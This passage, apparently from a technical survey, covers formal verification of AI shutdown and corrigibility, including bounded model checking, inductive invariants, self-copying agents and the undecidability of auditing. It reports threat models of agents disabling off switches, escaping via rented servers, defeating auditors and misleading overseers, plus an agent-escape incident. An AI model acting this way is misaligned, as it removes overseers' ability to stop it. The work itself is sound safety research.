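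A robot with a single ReLU can show how this works. It drives towards the wire of its off switch and will cut the wire if it gets there. The state is the robot's distance *x* from the wire, which starts between 2 and 3 metres. The network computes *a* = max(0, *x* − 1). At each step the robot moves *a*/2 metres if the floor is dry and *a* metres if it is wet. It therefore slows down as it approaches and should stop a metre short of the wire.

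The requirements are formulas in a bounded version of CTL. Its basic formulas are linear inequalities such as *x* > 0, and each temporal operator has a step count. EX<sup>*k*</sup>φ means φ holds after exactly *k* steps on some run, and AX<sup>*k*</sup>φ means it does so on every run. Bounded safety, AG<sup>*k*</sup>φ, is short for AX<sup>1</sup>φ ∧ … ∧ AX<sup>*k*</sup>φ, so AG<sup>*k*</sup>(*x* > 0) means the wire survives the first *k* steps on every run.

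This language can also express a bounded version of the gridworld requirement that shutdown stay possible. At each of the first *k* steps, if the agent is on, some run must reach "off" within *m* more steps. If that formula fails, the switch may still work, because shutdown might take *m* + 1 steps.

### Two algorithms for finding a violation

Akintunde and colleagues translate the search for a violation into a mixed-integer linear program. This is a set of linear inequalities in which some of the variables must be whole numbers. The whole-number variables represent the bend in each ReLU. If the unit's input *z* always lies between *l* and *u*, where *l* is negative and *u* positive, its output *y* satisfies

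*y* ≥ 0, *y* ≥ *z*, *y* ≤ *u*δ, *y* ≤ *z* − *l*(1 − δ),

where δ is 0 or 1. If δ = 1, the inequalities force *y* to equal *z*, and if δ = 0, they force *y* to be 0. The program contains one such set for every ReLU at every step, together with inequalities for the starting states, the environment and the violation. A solver then looks for values that satisfy all of them. If it finds some, they describe a run that breaks the requirement. If there are none, the requirement holds from every starting state, even though there are infinitely many.

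The *monolithic* algorithm uses a single program for all the environment's branches, with extra 0–1 variables that select a branch at each step. The *compositional* algorithm creates a separate program for each sequence of branches, so the robot example has one for "dry, dry, wet", another for "dry, wet, wet" and so on. With *b* branches per step, a requirement such as AX<sup>*k*</sup>φ needs *b<sup>k</sup>* programs, but each is easier to solve, and several processors can share the work and stop as soon as one of them finds a violation. Both algorithms are exact, apart from the solver's numerical tolerance of one millionth.

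The test case was VerticalCAS, an aircraft collision-avoidance system that gives the pilot one of nine instructions every second. It has nine networks, one for each possible previous instruction, each with five hidden layers of 20 units. Pilots can respond with any acceleration in a range, which the model reduces to three values, so the results do not cover the accelerations in between. At the start, another aircraft is 129 to 133 feet below, and the pilot's aircraft is descending towards it at one of four speeds. The two aircraft must be more than 100 feet apart vertically after exactly *k* seconds.

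At the slowest descent, 19.5 feet per second, no violation exists, so the compositional algorithm has to solve every program. The times were:

| Seconds ahead | Sequences of branches | Monolithic | Compositional, one at a time | Compositional, eight in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.04 s | 0.7 s | 0.6 s |
| 3 | 27 | 23 s | 26 s | 11 s |
| 4 | 81 | over 2 h | 110 s | 40 s |
| 6 | 729 | over 2 h | 2,174 s | 797 s |

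Violations took less time to find. With a descent of 22.5 feet per second, the sequential version took about a second to find one at the third second of the run. In that run, the system tells the pilot to climb every time, and the pilot responds with the weakest acceleration that the model allows. The model's equations give vertical gaps of about 110.5, 100.1 and 97.7 feet after one, two and three seconds. The aircraft were still safe by about an inch after two seconds, so a check that ended there would have missed this violation.

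The choice of formula also matters. At the steepest descent, the aircraft were within 100 feet of each other for four of the six seconds but had separated by the sixth, so checking only that second with AX<sup>6</sup> would have missed the danger. An agent might likewise disconnect its off switch for a few steps and then reconnect it. Verifying the switch therefore requires AG<sup>*k*</sup>, which covers every step up to *k*.

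Akintunde and colleagues also prove how hard these checks are in general. Checking AG<sup>*k*</sup> is coNP-complete. If a violation exists, a computer can confirm it in polynomial time from one starting state and one path, but finding that path may take far longer. For bounded CTL as a whole, the upper bound is coNExpTime, which allows exponential time even to confirm a violation. The extra difficulty comes from formulas that mix "every run" with "some run". Evidence that shutdown is impossible within *m* steps has to cover every branch of a tree. The problem is also PSpace-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

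### Why no algorithm covers unlimited time

Without the limit on the number of steps, the problem becomes undecidable. Akintunde and colleagues prove this for requirements of the form AF α, such as "every run eventually reaches off".

The reason is that a single real number can store unlimited data. The number 0.1202 can store the list 1, 2, 0, 2. To put a 2 at the front of the list, the system adds 2 and divides by 10, which gives 0.21202. To remove it, the system multiplies by 10 and subtracts 2. It can read the first digit by comparing the number with 0.1 and 0.2. These operations are all piecewise linear, like the functions that ReLU networks compute. With two such numbers as memory, the system can carry out any computation, so determining whether it ever reaches a given state amounts to determining whether an arbitrary program halts.

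The proof works even if the environment has no randomness, there is only one starting state and the agent does nothing. Such a system has only one run, which either reaches a given state or avoids it forever, so "the agent never disables the switch" is also undecidable. The difficulty therefore comes from unlimited time and precision, and replacing the network with simpler code would not remove it.

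A real controller stores its numbers in a fixed amount of memory, so it is a finite system and the theorem does not apply to it. This helps very little in practice, because four 64-bit numbers have 2<sup>256</sup> possible combinations, far too many to list.

### A check of depth 20 and a wire that lasts 50 steps

*Bounded model checking* looks for violations only up to a chosen number of steps, called the depth. Suppose the wire to the off switch has 50 layers of armour, and the robot can scrape off one layer per step. A check at any depth up to 49 finds no run that cuts the wire, but a check at depth 50 does. An engineer who stopped at depth 20 would have proved only that the wire stays whole for 20 steps.

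A bounded check can therefore refute "the wire is always whole" but not prove it. For "the agent is eventually off", the check proves the requirement if every run reaches "off" within 20 steps. If some run does not, the check is inconclusive, because that run might still reach "off" later.

In a finite model, some depth is always enough. *Semi-Automated Modular Formal Verification of Critical Software* (2024) calls *k* a *completeness threshold* for a model *T* and a formula φ if

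*T* ⊨<sub>*k*</sub> φ ⇒ *T* ⊨ φ.

This means that if φ holds on the beginnings of all runs up to length *k*, it holds on all complete runs. For a simple safety property, one such threshold is the model's *diameter*, the most steps that the shortest path from one state to another can take. If a bad state is reachable, it can be reached within that many steps. The scraping robot has 51 states, one for each number of layers left, and its diameter is 50. For a simple liveness property, the engineer can use the *recurrence diameter*, the length of the longest path that visits no state twice.

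These depths can be impractically large, since a model with thirty yes-or-no facts may have a diameter of many millions. A smaller threshold may exist, but finding the smallest one is generally as hard as solving the original problem. In the wire example, if the robot can never cut the wire, even 0 meets the definition, because the conclusion is true anyway. If the robot can cut it, the smallest threshold is the fewest steps in which it can do so. Anyone who knew the smallest threshold would therefore only need to check that the wire is whole at the start to tell whether it is safe.

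With an unbounded counter, there may be no sufficient depth. Suppose the robot counts the boxes it delivers and cuts the wire when the count reaches some number *n* written in its program. An engineer who doesn't know *n* cannot choose a safe depth, because for every depth *k* there is a robot with *n* = *k* + 1 that passes the check and cuts the wire one step later. The diameter doesn't give a usable depth either, because the unbounded counter makes it infinite.

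Neural-network agents have a similar problem. Bounded checks of Akintunde and colleagues' systems always give an answer, but no algorithm can calculate a completeness threshold for every such system. If one could, running the bounded check to that depth would decide whether the agent ever disables its switch, and that question is undecidable in general.

Thresholds are still useful when an engineer can find them for only part of a problem. *Completeness Thresholds for Memory Safety* (2023) notes that bounded checks of software are often practical only for very small sizes. In one example, a program has two sizes that can grow without limit. Checking the first at the value 2 covers all its other values, which saves enough time to check the second up to 15, although the guarantee for the second remains bounded.

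### A finite proof for endless runs

An inductive invariant can cover runs of any length without a threshold. In the warehouse example from the first section, "the wire is whole" was such an invariant once the wire ran through conduit. Often the requirement is true but not inductive, so the engineer has to strengthen it.

Suppose a locked cabinet protects the wire. The agent can open the cabinet and cut the wire if it has the key, but not otherwise. It starts without the key, and no step in the model gives it the key.

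| State | Wire | Agent has the key | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (initial) | whole | no | 1 |
| 2 | whole | yes | 2, 3 |
| 3 | cut | yes | 3 |

Only state 1 is reachable, so the wire is always whole. But "the wire is whole" is not inductive, because it is also true in state 2, and a step from there leads to state 3. A proof tool that tests whether steps preserve the condition considers every state where the condition is true, including unreachable ones, so it would report the step from 2 to 3. The engineer then has to find out whether the agent can ever get into state 2. Since nothing gives it the key, she strengthens the condition to "the wire is whole and the agent has no key". The proof has three parts:

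1. Base case: in the initial state, the wire is whole and the agent has no key.
2. Step: suppose the condition holds in some state. The agent cannot cut the wire, because cutting it takes a key. It also cannot get the key, because no step provides one. The condition therefore still holds in the next state.
3. Conclusion: the condition holds at the start, so it holds after one step, therefore after two, and so on for any number of steps. It implies that the wire is whole, so the wire is whole at every point of every run.

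This proof is finite because its second part involves only one state and the next, so an unlimited counter of boxes, as in the warehouse, makes no difference. If a maintenance worker could leave the key within the agent's reach, the model would need an arrow from state 1 to state 2. The strengthened condition would fail at that arrow, showing the engineer exactly which step is dangerous.

The same method works for the robot with one ReLU. The property *x* > 0, meaning that the wire is ahead of the robot, is inductive without strengthening. If *x* is at most 1, the network outputs 0 and the robot stays still. If *x* is greater than 1, the robot moves at most *x* − 1 metres, which leaves it at least a metre from the wire. This proof covers infinitely many states and runs of any length.

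For larger networks, a program has to find the invariant. *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (Hosseini and Lomuscio, 2023) introduced the first sound algorithm for verifying agents with recurrent networks, which have memory, over unlimited time. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) extended this work to several agents and to all LTL formulas. It also showed that the general problem is undecidable, so the method returns "unknown" for some systems.

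The algorithm looks for an invariant in two ways. The first starts from the initial states and keeps adding the states reachable in one more step, until a step adds nothing new. In the cabinet example it would stop immediately with state 1, which is "the wire is whole and the agent has no key". The second starts from every possible state and applies the step repeatedly, until every state that remains meets the requirement. The second way suits a controller that returns the system to safety from any starting state.

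Both searches would return "unknown" for the one-ReLU robot, although a person can see the right condition at once. On a dry floor, the robot halves its distance from the one-metre mark at every step but never reaches it, so the first search adds new positions forever. The second search includes a robot that is already at the wire and stays there, so the remaining states never all meet the requirement.

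They do succeed on some standard problems. In Cart Pole, a cart has to keep a pole upright by moving left and right. Hosseini and colleagues proved that a network with two recurrent layers of 16 units keeps the pole within each of four limits, from 4.5 to 18 degrees, forever. Each proof took less than 12 seconds. A network with a single layer of 16 units failed all four. The proofs apply to a piecewise-linear approximation of the true equations of motion, which involve sines and cosines.

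A direct search may find an invariant for a network that only has to handle Cart Pole with a short memory. Another approach divides the proof between two tools. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study on automated drug delivery, describes one such method, called VerSAILLE. Engineers first use a proof assistant to show that any controller that stays within certain limits is safe forever, then check that the network stays within them. For the one-ReLU robot, the limits could be "move at most *x* − 1 metres if *x* is greater than 1, and otherwise stay still". The check only has to consider the network's response to one input at a time, and the proof about unlimited time applies to any network that passes.

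Engineers can also train a second neural network to serve as the certificate. Abate (2025), in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, describes training this network on samples of the system's behaviour and then using a solver to check that the certificate holds in general. The guarantee comes from the solver, so it does not depend on how well the training went. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) notes that this check often takes too much computation for complex control tasks, and proposes checking the certificate while the system runs, over a short period ahead.

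### How large the network can be

*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) reports results over a limited time on 12 problems from a 2025 competition. Its tool, CLIPPER, encloses the reachable states in boxes and divides the boxes where the result is too imprecise. If the boxes contain no unsafe states, the system is safe for that time. Otherwise, the result may be inconclusive, because the boxes can include states that the system can't reach.

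| Problem | Hidden layers | Steps | CLIPPER's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stabilising a cart (TORA 1) | 3 × 100 units | 20 | certified in 0.7 s |
| Driving a unicycle model of a car | 1 × 500 units | 50 | certified in 79 s |
| Controlling a rigid body's attitude | 3 × 64 units | 30 | certified in 3.5 s |
| Docking a spacecraft | 2 × 256 units | 40 | inconclusive |
| Flying a quadrotor | 3 × 64 units | 50 | inconclusive |

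None of the five other tools in the comparison solved the last two problems either. Network size is only part of the difficulty. The quadrotor's network is about as large as the attitude-control network, but the quadrotor has 12 state variables instead of six. The cart's network has about 21,000 weights and biases, and the docking network has about 68,000.

These figures are a large improvement. Two older tools used mixed-integer programs, as Akintunde and colleagues did, and on the unicycle one took over an hour and the other over four hours. Hosseini and colleagues checked a recurrent network with two layers of 32 units on a simulated moon lander, covering ten steps in under ten minutes. An earlier method exceeded the 10,000-second time limit at six steps.

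CLIPPER's results cover only the stated number of steps. According to *Vancomycert*, tools of this kind accumulate approximation errors from step to step, so they can't give guarantees for unlimited time. Akinwande and colleagues point out that verifiers can handle larger networks when they examine the network by itself, because they don't have to follow its effects through the environment. This makes VerSAILLE's division of labour attractive.

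Even so, language models often have billions of parameters, far more than any network in these experiments, so nobody could use these methods to check that a language model will never choose to disable its off switch. Engineers can instead allow the model to produce any output and prove an invariant about the software that carries out its actions.

### An agent that copies itself

A proof may also have to cover an unlimited number of agents. An agent with access to other computers could start copies of itself, and an off switch that stops only the original is not much use, so the requirement should be that every copy stops. For any fixed number of copies, the model may be finite, in which case a model checker can decide whether they all stop, but no series of such checks covers every number.

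Apt and Kozen (1986), in *Limits for automatic verification of finite-state concurrent systems*, proved that this problem is undecidable in general. Given a rule that produces a finite system for each number *n*, no algorithm can always decide whether a property holds for every *n*. One way to see why is to let each copy store one symbol. With no limit on the number of copies, the group then has enough memory to carry out any computation. The copies play the role that the digits of a real number played in Akintunde and colleagues' proof.

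For some restricted kinds of system, checking a certain number of copies, called a *cutoff*, settles the question for every larger number. A cutoff is like a completeness threshold, but it counts copies instead of steps. *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems* (2013) proves that, for a class of systems in which agents take turns to act, checking a system of *m* agents is enough if the formula refers to *m* agents at a time. "No copy ever holds the key" refers to one agent, so checking a single copy would settle it. "No two copies ever hold both halves of the key" would need two. The formula cannot use the operator "next", because adding copies makes each one wait longer for its turn.

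The restrictions on the system are essential. In the earlier example, one robot can cut the wire only while another lifts a cover. The property "no robot ever cuts the wire" refers to one robot at a time, yet it is true with one robot and false with two. A theorem with a cutoff of one therefore cannot apply to these robots, and an engineer has to check that her system meets the theorem's conditions before she relies on a small test.

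*Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell, 2024) proves a related result for agents that use neural networks to perceive their surroundings and ordinary code to choose their actions. It reduces verification for any number of agents to checking systems with a bounded number of agents. In the paper's model, an agent can observe which actions the group has taken, but not which agents took them or how many did. The requirements are written in bounded CTL, so the result holds for any number of agents only over a limited time.

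Their example is a colony that needs a guard. In one version, every agent starts with 2 points of health. An agent loses 1 point by guarding and regains 1 by resting while another agent guards. If nobody guards, every agent loses 2. An agent with only 1 point has to rest. A lone agent therefore dies within two rounds whatever it does, but two can survive by taking turns. Because the number of agents matters, Kouvaros and colleagues also look for the number above which a property always holds. The same effect could be dangerous for an off switch, because several copies of an agent may be able to keep each other running when one could not.

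These theorems assume that the number of agents is fixed at the start of a run, but a self-copying agent increases it during the run. An engineer can represent this by giving each copy a dormant state and letting running copies wake dormant ones. She then has to check that the waking step satisfies the restrictions of the theorem she wants to use.

An inductive invariant can cover any number of copies over unlimited time. Suppose the off switch cuts the power to a whole room of computers. The condition "every running copy is on a computer in this room" is true at the start, when only the original is running. If copies cannot leave the room or start new copies outside it, every step preserves the condition. So whenever the overseer presses the switch, all the copies lose power, however many there are. If a copy can rent a server elsewhere and run a new copy on it, that step breaks the condition,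 and the engineer has to prevent the rental or extend the switch to the new server.

Automatic tools can search for violations of this kind too. *SMT-based Safety Verification of Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a search that works backwards from the unsafe states without fixing the number of agents, for example to check that two agents will never be in a restricted area together. An engineer could define the unsafe state as "a copy is running outside the room". The paper distinguishes this search from asking whether some agent has a strategy for preventing the unsafe state, which is the question ATL addresses.

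## A provably corrigible agent and the undecidability of auditing an arbitrary one

The checks so far began with an existing agent. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) instead designs an agent's goals and proves that its best policy is to wait for the overseer's approval and leave the off switch alone. Nayebi also shows that no algorithm can decide, for every agent that somebody else has built or altered, whether it will ever interfere with its shutdown.

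### The off-switch game

Nayebi builds on *The Off-Switch Game*, in which a robot can carry out a plan at once, bypassing the overseer; announce the plan and wait; or switch itself off. If it waits, the overseer either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The robot wants to do what is best for the overseer but doesn't know how much the plan is worth to him. Shutdown is worth 0.

Suppose the robot believes its plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. If the overseer knows the plan's value and always chooses correctly, waiting is worth 6, because he allows the good plan and stops the bad one. If he chooses wrongly with probability *e*, waiting is worth 6 − 10*e*, so the robot bypasses him once he is wrong more than 40% of the time. A robot that is 95% sure of its plan bypasses him once he is wrong more than 5% of the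 time. People would sometimes want the robot to do this. The paper's example is a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not offer the child an off switch. But the robot's deference then depends on its own estimate of the overseer's competence.

Nayebi wanted deference that does not depend on this estimate, and proved it for a *partially observable* version of the game. The agent and the overseer each see only part of the true state of the world, and the agent can send the overseer a message along with its move.

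### Five scores in order of priority

The agent's goal combines five scores:

1. **Deference** (*U*<sub>1</sub>) is +1 if the agent waits and −1 if it acts without approval or switches itself off.
2. **Switch access** (*U*<sub>2</sub>) is 0 if the agent's move leaves the expected chance that the switch works unchanged, and falls to −1 as the change grows.
3. **Truthfulness** (*U*<sub>3</sub>) is +1 if everything the agent tells the overseer is true, and −1 otherwise.
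4. **Low impact** (*U*<sub>4</sub>) is 0 if the move leaves a list of other measures unchanged, such as the state of the power supply, and falls to −1 as they change.
5. **Task reward** (*U*<sub>5</sub>) is the ordinary value of the work, between −*B* and *B*.

The agent maximises α<sub>1</sub>*U*<sub>1</sub> + … + α<sub>5</sub>*U*<sub>5</sub>, with weights that decrease from α<sub>1</sub> to α<sub>5</sub>. Decreasing weights alone would not create a strict priority, because a large task reward could still outweigh a small loss of deference. The weights therefore also have to satisfy three inequalities:

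α<sub>1</sub> > α<sub>3</sub> + ½α<sub>4</sub> + *B*α<sub>5</sub>,  α<sub>3</sub> > ½α<sub>4</sub> + *B*α<sub>5</sub>,  α<sub>4</sub> > (2*B*/*c*)α<sub>5</sub>,

where *c* is the size of the smallest impact penalty other than zero. With *B* = 10 and *c* = ½, the weights 100, 80, 60, 50 and 1 will do.

Suppose the agent has a plan that would earn 10, the highest possible task reward, and knows that the overseer is about to reject the plan by mistake, which would reduce the reward by 10. The agent can disable the switch and carry out the plan, or it can wait and let the overseer turn it off.

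| Score | Weight | Disable the switch and act | Wait and be turned off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deference | 100 | −1 | +1 |
| Switch access | 80 | −1 | 0 |
| Truthfulness | 60 | +1 | +1 |
| Low impact | 50 | −½ | 0 |
| Task reward | 1 | +10 | −10 |
| Weighted total | | −135 | 150 |

The agent waits, even though waiting gives the worst possible result for the task. If all five weights were 1, disabling the switch would score 8.5 and waiting would score −8, so the agent would disable the switch.

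### What the single-round theorem proves

Nayebi's first theorem is that under every optimal policy in the single-round game, the agent waits, preserves access to the switch, tells the truth, has the least possible impact and, subject to those requirements, does the task as well as it can. The proof takes any policy under which the agent sometimes acts or switches itself off, and replaces those moves with waiting. With the weights above, this gains 200 points for deference and loses at most 190 elsewhere (120 for truthfulness, 50 for impact and 20 for the task). Waiting therefore always scores at least 10 points more, however bad the overseer's judgement is.

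The proof concerns the agent's incentives and assumes that the switch works. In the game, the agent can disable the switch only by acting without approval, and a refusal always shuts the agent down. The theorem does not rule out a robot that breaks the switch's wire by driving over it while waiting for approval, because the game has no such move.

It also leaves the agent considerable influence over the overseer's decision. After maximizing the first four scores, the agent chooses the truthful message with the highest expected task reward, given how the overseer is likely to reply. If a repair would save money but inconvenience customers, and the task reward counts only the money, the agent could mention the saving and omit the inconvenience. This would violate the noninterference requirement from the chatbot example, since the agent's message changes the overseer's decision. A revised version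 of Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, published in workshop proceedings in February 2026, relies on the impact score to block truthful but misleading statements that lead to irreversible outcomes, but this works only for outcomes that the list of measures covers.

The revised version also corrects the baseline for the second and fourth scores. The 2025 definition compared the agent's move with a world in which nothing changed. If an overseer disconnected the switch for maintenance, the agent's score would fall, and in a longer game this could give the agent a reason to stop the overseer. The new definition compares the move with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing.

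Nayebi motivates the five separate scores with another theorem, that no single reward can make an agent corrigible in every environment where it can rewrite its own rewards. But the agent still maximises a single number, the sum of the five scores. If the game let it replace that sum with a higher constant, it would have the same incentive to do so as any other agent. It avoids the impossibility result because the game doesn't allow this.

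A further theorem allows for errors. If the learned total is never wrong by more than ε<sub>model</sub>, and the policy falls short of the best one by at most ε<sub>ctrl</sub>, the chance of an unapproved action, a lie or an avoidable impact is at most *C*(ε<sub>ctrl</sub> + 4ε<sub>model</sub>). The weights determine *C*, which is 0.32 in the example. If both errors are 0.1, on a total that can range from −300 to 170, the bound is 16%. The theorem requires a limit on the largest error in any situation, although the paper's abstract describes the condition as a limit on mean-squared error. The largest error is much harder to bound for a neural network, which can be accurate on average and badly wrong in a rare case.

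Deference does not guarantee a good outcome either. If every plan is worth −2, shutdown is worth −1 and the overseer approves everything, the agent defers perfectly and does harm every time. Nayebi has to add the vigilance and caution conditions from Carey and Everitt to prove that the overseer benefits.

### Many rounds

In the longer game, the agent plays *T* rounds and may start new agents. The new agents inherit its five scores by definition, so the theorem assumes that they are corrigible. A discount factor γ makes later rounds count for less, so a point two rounds ahead is worth γ<sup>2</sup> of a point now.

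The proof again replaces an unsafe move with waiting, but the replacement may now also affect every later round. The gain in the current round therefore has to exceed the proof's upper bound on the later loss, which is 2*B*<sub>max</sub>γ/(1 − γ). Here *B*<sub>max</sub> is α<sub>1</sub> + α<sub>2</sub> + α<sub>3</sub> + α<sub>4</sub> + *B*α<sub>5</sub>, and every round's total lies between −*B*<sub>max</sub> and *B*<sub>max</sub>. This condition can hold only if γ is below 1/9, although Nayebi states that suitable weights exist for γ up to 1/3 if *c* has its largest value of 1. Avoiding an impact gains less than α<sub>4</sub>, while *B*<sub>max</sub> is more than 4α<sub>4</sub> because α<sub>1</sub>, α<sub>2</sub> and α<sub>3</sub> are each larger than α<sub>4</sub>, so 8γ/(1 − γ) must be below 1. Such an agent is very short-sighted, since a point two rounds ahead is worth at most about 1%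 of a point now.

For larger values of γ, Nayebi suggests clipping the rewards to a smaller range. If this limits every round's total to between −*M* and *M*, the current gain is at most 2*M*, while the later loss can reach 2*M*γ/(1 − γ). When γ is ½ or more, this possible loss is at least as large as the maximum gain, so such clipping can't satisfy the condition.

The multi-round bounds are also weak:

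- The bound on the chance of failure contains the factor 1 + 1/γ + … + 1/γ<sup>*T*−1</sup>. With γ = 1/9 and 20 rounds, this is more than 10<sup>18</sup>, so even minute errors make the bound useless.
- A "control meter" measures the loss of oversight on a scale from 0 to 1. The theorem limits the chance that it ever passes λ to exp(−λ<sup>2</sup>/2*T*). For λ = 0.9 and 100 rounds, that limit is 99.6%.
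- The guarantee that people benefit requires the average task reward in the worst safe situation to be at least *B*, which is already the maximum. Even then it holds only if the errors are zero.

The remaining result holds only for an agent without errors that cares very little about the future. The revised version describes the work as a formal framework, not a ready-made solution for current language models.

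### An agent that waits for a program to halt

Nayebi then considers an attacker who overwrites the agent's goals. An auditor receives the altered program and must determine whether it could ever violate corrigibility, for example by cutting the wire to its off switch.

The proof that no algorithm can audit every agent uses a family of agents built from computer programs. For any program *P*, the agent *A<sub>P</sub>* simulates *P* one step at a time and does nothing else unless *P* halts, in which case it cuts the wire. The agent is therefore safe exactly when *P* never halts, so an algorithm that could audit every agent could also decide whether any given program halts, which no algorithm can do.

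No algorithm can determine, for every program and input, whether the program halts, as Turing showed in 1936. Suppose an algorithm *D* could. A programmer could then write a program *G* that reads the text of any program and uses *D* to predict whether that program halts when it reads its own text. If *D* predicts that the program halts, *G* runs forever; otherwise, *G* halts. When *G* reads its own text, it does the opposite of what *D* predicts, so *D* is wrong about *G*.

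Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, gives an example that needs no unknown program. In a version adapted to the off switch, an agent checks each even number from 4 upwards and cuts the wire if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. This agent is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians have not settled. An auditor can understand every line of its code and still not know whether it is safe. Running it for a million steps does not reveal a violation either.

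A language model always finishes computing its next output, so its individual decisions don't raise this problem. But *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) shows that the problem returns when the model can run programs as tools. In its example, an agent waits for a harmless program to finish before running a dangerous one, so whether the dangerous program ever runs depends on whether the harmless one halts. The paper also shows how an agent can defeat any auditor that always answers "safe" or "unsafe". The agent runs the auditor on its own code, then behaves dangerously if the answer is "safe" and harmlessly if it is "unsafe". An auditor can avoid this by sometimes answering "unknown", as Hosseini and Lomuscio's algorithm does.

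The argument predates its application to off switches. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016, journal version 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues asked whether people could keep a superintelligent machine from causing harm, even if they could write perfectly reliable control strategies in a programming language. Containing the machine requires deciding in advance whether running a given program on given data will harm humans. They reduced the halting problem to this "harming problem", which proves that it is undecidable. Nayebi's proof has the same structure but replaces harm with a violation of corrigibility. This makes the result more concrete, because cutting a wire is easier to define than harming people, and it shows that a narrower requirement does not avoid undecidability.

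### A fixed number of steps

The halting argument assumes that the agent can run for an unlimited time. If the auditor asks only about the first *H* steps, he can in principle check every sequence of actions. With 10 possible actions and 20 steps, there are 10<sup>20</sup> sequences. At a billion sequences per second, checking them all would take about 3,000 years, and each further step would multiply the time by ten. A model checker avoids checking every sequence separately when many lead to the same state, as in the gridworld. This helps less with a language-model agent, because its state normally includes everything it has read and written so far.

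Nayebi calls audits over a limited time a "decidable island" and claims that they are efficient, meaning that the problem belongs to BPP, the class of problems that a randomised algorithm can solve in polynomial time with a small chance of error on any input. The proposed algorithm runs the agent many times for *H* steps, records whether the agent violated corrigibility in each run, and adds random noise to the results to protect privacy. It reports "safe" if the estimated rate of violations is below ¼.

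But Nayebi defines a safe agent as one with exactly zero probability of a violation within *H* steps. An agent that cuts the wire in one run out of ten is unsafe by this definition, yet the audit would almost certainly pass it, so the proof does not establish the claim.

A different algorithm is unlikely to make the audit both fast and reliable. Consider an agent that tosses a coin to set each of 100 variables in a logical formula to true or false, and cuts the wire if those values make the formula true. If only one combination makes it true, the agent cuts the wire about once in 10<sup>30</sup> runs. The agent is safe exactly when no combination makes the formula true. A fast randomised audit that got every such case right could be used to solve every problem in NP quickly, which most computer scientists think is impossible. This difficulty matches Akintunde and colleagues' result that checking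 bounded safety is coNP-complete.

Sampling can still support a weaker claim. If an auditor sees no violations in 1,000 independent runs, he can be 95% confident that the agent's violation rate is below about 0.3% under the tested conditions.

The privacy claim has a similar gap. A *zero-knowledge proof* lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Nayebi presents the audit as keeping a company's model weights secret. But in the proof, the company sends no messages. The auditor runs the test himself, so he learns nothing from the company during the audit, which satisfies the definition of zero knowledge. To run the test, though, he must already have the agent, or at least be able to run it. To hide the weights from him, a company would need a different protocol, in which it commits to particular weights and then proves a statement about them.

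### "For all" and "there exists"

Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, explain why it is easier to show that an agent is unsafe than that it is safe. Let Viol(*P*, *x*, *s*) mean that program *P*, given input *x*, commits a violation within *s* steps. Anyone can check this for particular values by running the program. The two claims are then

- *P* is unsafe: ∃*x* ∃*s* Viol(*P*, *x*, *s*)
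- *P* is safe: ∀*x* ∀*s* ¬Viol(*P*, *x*, *s*)

Logicians call the first form Σ<sub>1</sub> and the second Π<sub>1</sub>. A single run can prove a Σ<sub>1</sub> claim, but a Π<sub>1</sub> claim covers infinitely many cases, so no finite list of harmless runs can prove it.

Kang and Kim then ask whether a good enough AI system could find the violations that ordinary tests miss. They model it as a candidate generator, which proposes attacks on a program, and a stopping rule, which sets how many attacks to try. The auditor answers "unsafe" if any attack works and "no violation found" otherwise. They prove that for every computable generator and stopping rule, the auditor answers "no violation found" for infinitely many unsafe programs.

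The method must miss infinitely many unsafe programs. If it missed only finitely many, someone could list them in a table for the auditor to check before answering. The corrected method would always be right, which contradicts the undecidability of the problem. This applies equally to a generator that lists attacks in alphabetical order and to a model trained on every attack ever written. A better generator finds more violations within its budget, but finding none still doesn't prove that a program is safe.

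The result does not show that the missed programs are common. Pérez-Acle ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and on self-referential programs, and concluded that the obstacle arises with adversarial programs, not typical ones. This is limited reassurance for an auditor whose agent may have come from an attacker.

Kang and Kim apply their analysis to an incident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and about 700 of them attacked the company Hugging Face. The environment had passed its tests, but the agents got out through a package registry by combining flaws the tests had not covered. The incident is a good example of how a system can pass its tests and still be unsafe. It is weaker evidence that undecidability matters in practice, since incomplete tests can miss a flaw even in a system that is easy to verify.

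Some off-switch requirements are harder still. Pérez-Acle studies a rule that a program must eventually answer every request, which corresponds to an agent that must eventually obey every press of its button:

| Requirement | Logical form | Can a finite record prove a violation? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never cuts the wire | for all steps | yes |
| After every press, the agent is off within ten steps | for all presses | yes |
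| After every press, the agent is eventually off | for all presses, there exists a step | no |

For each of these requirements, no algorithm can eventually confirm every agent that complies. For the last one, no algorithm can eventually detect every agent that violates it either, but a deadline makes violations detectable again, as it did for single runs.

Pérez-Acle reaches a similarly negative result for confidentiality, where a program must publish the same sequence of outputs whatever the secret is. This is consistent with the finding that two finite records can refute noninterference, because Pérez-Acle's rule ignores timing. If one run has published three items and the other only two, the second may just be slow. The HyperLTL formulas in the chatbot example compare the two runs at the same step, so any difference is immediately a violation.

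### Is the audit problem beyond every level?

Σ<sub>1</sub> and Π<sub>1</sub> are on the first level of the *arithmetical hierarchy*, which classifies problems by how often "for all" and "there exists" alternate in their definitions. "After every press, the agent is eventually off" switches once from "for all" to "there exists", so it is in Π<sub>2</sub>, on the second level. Kang and Kim put unsafe programs in Σ<sub>1</sub>, but Nayebi writes that verifying an altered agent "does not stabilize at any level of the arithmetical hierarchy".

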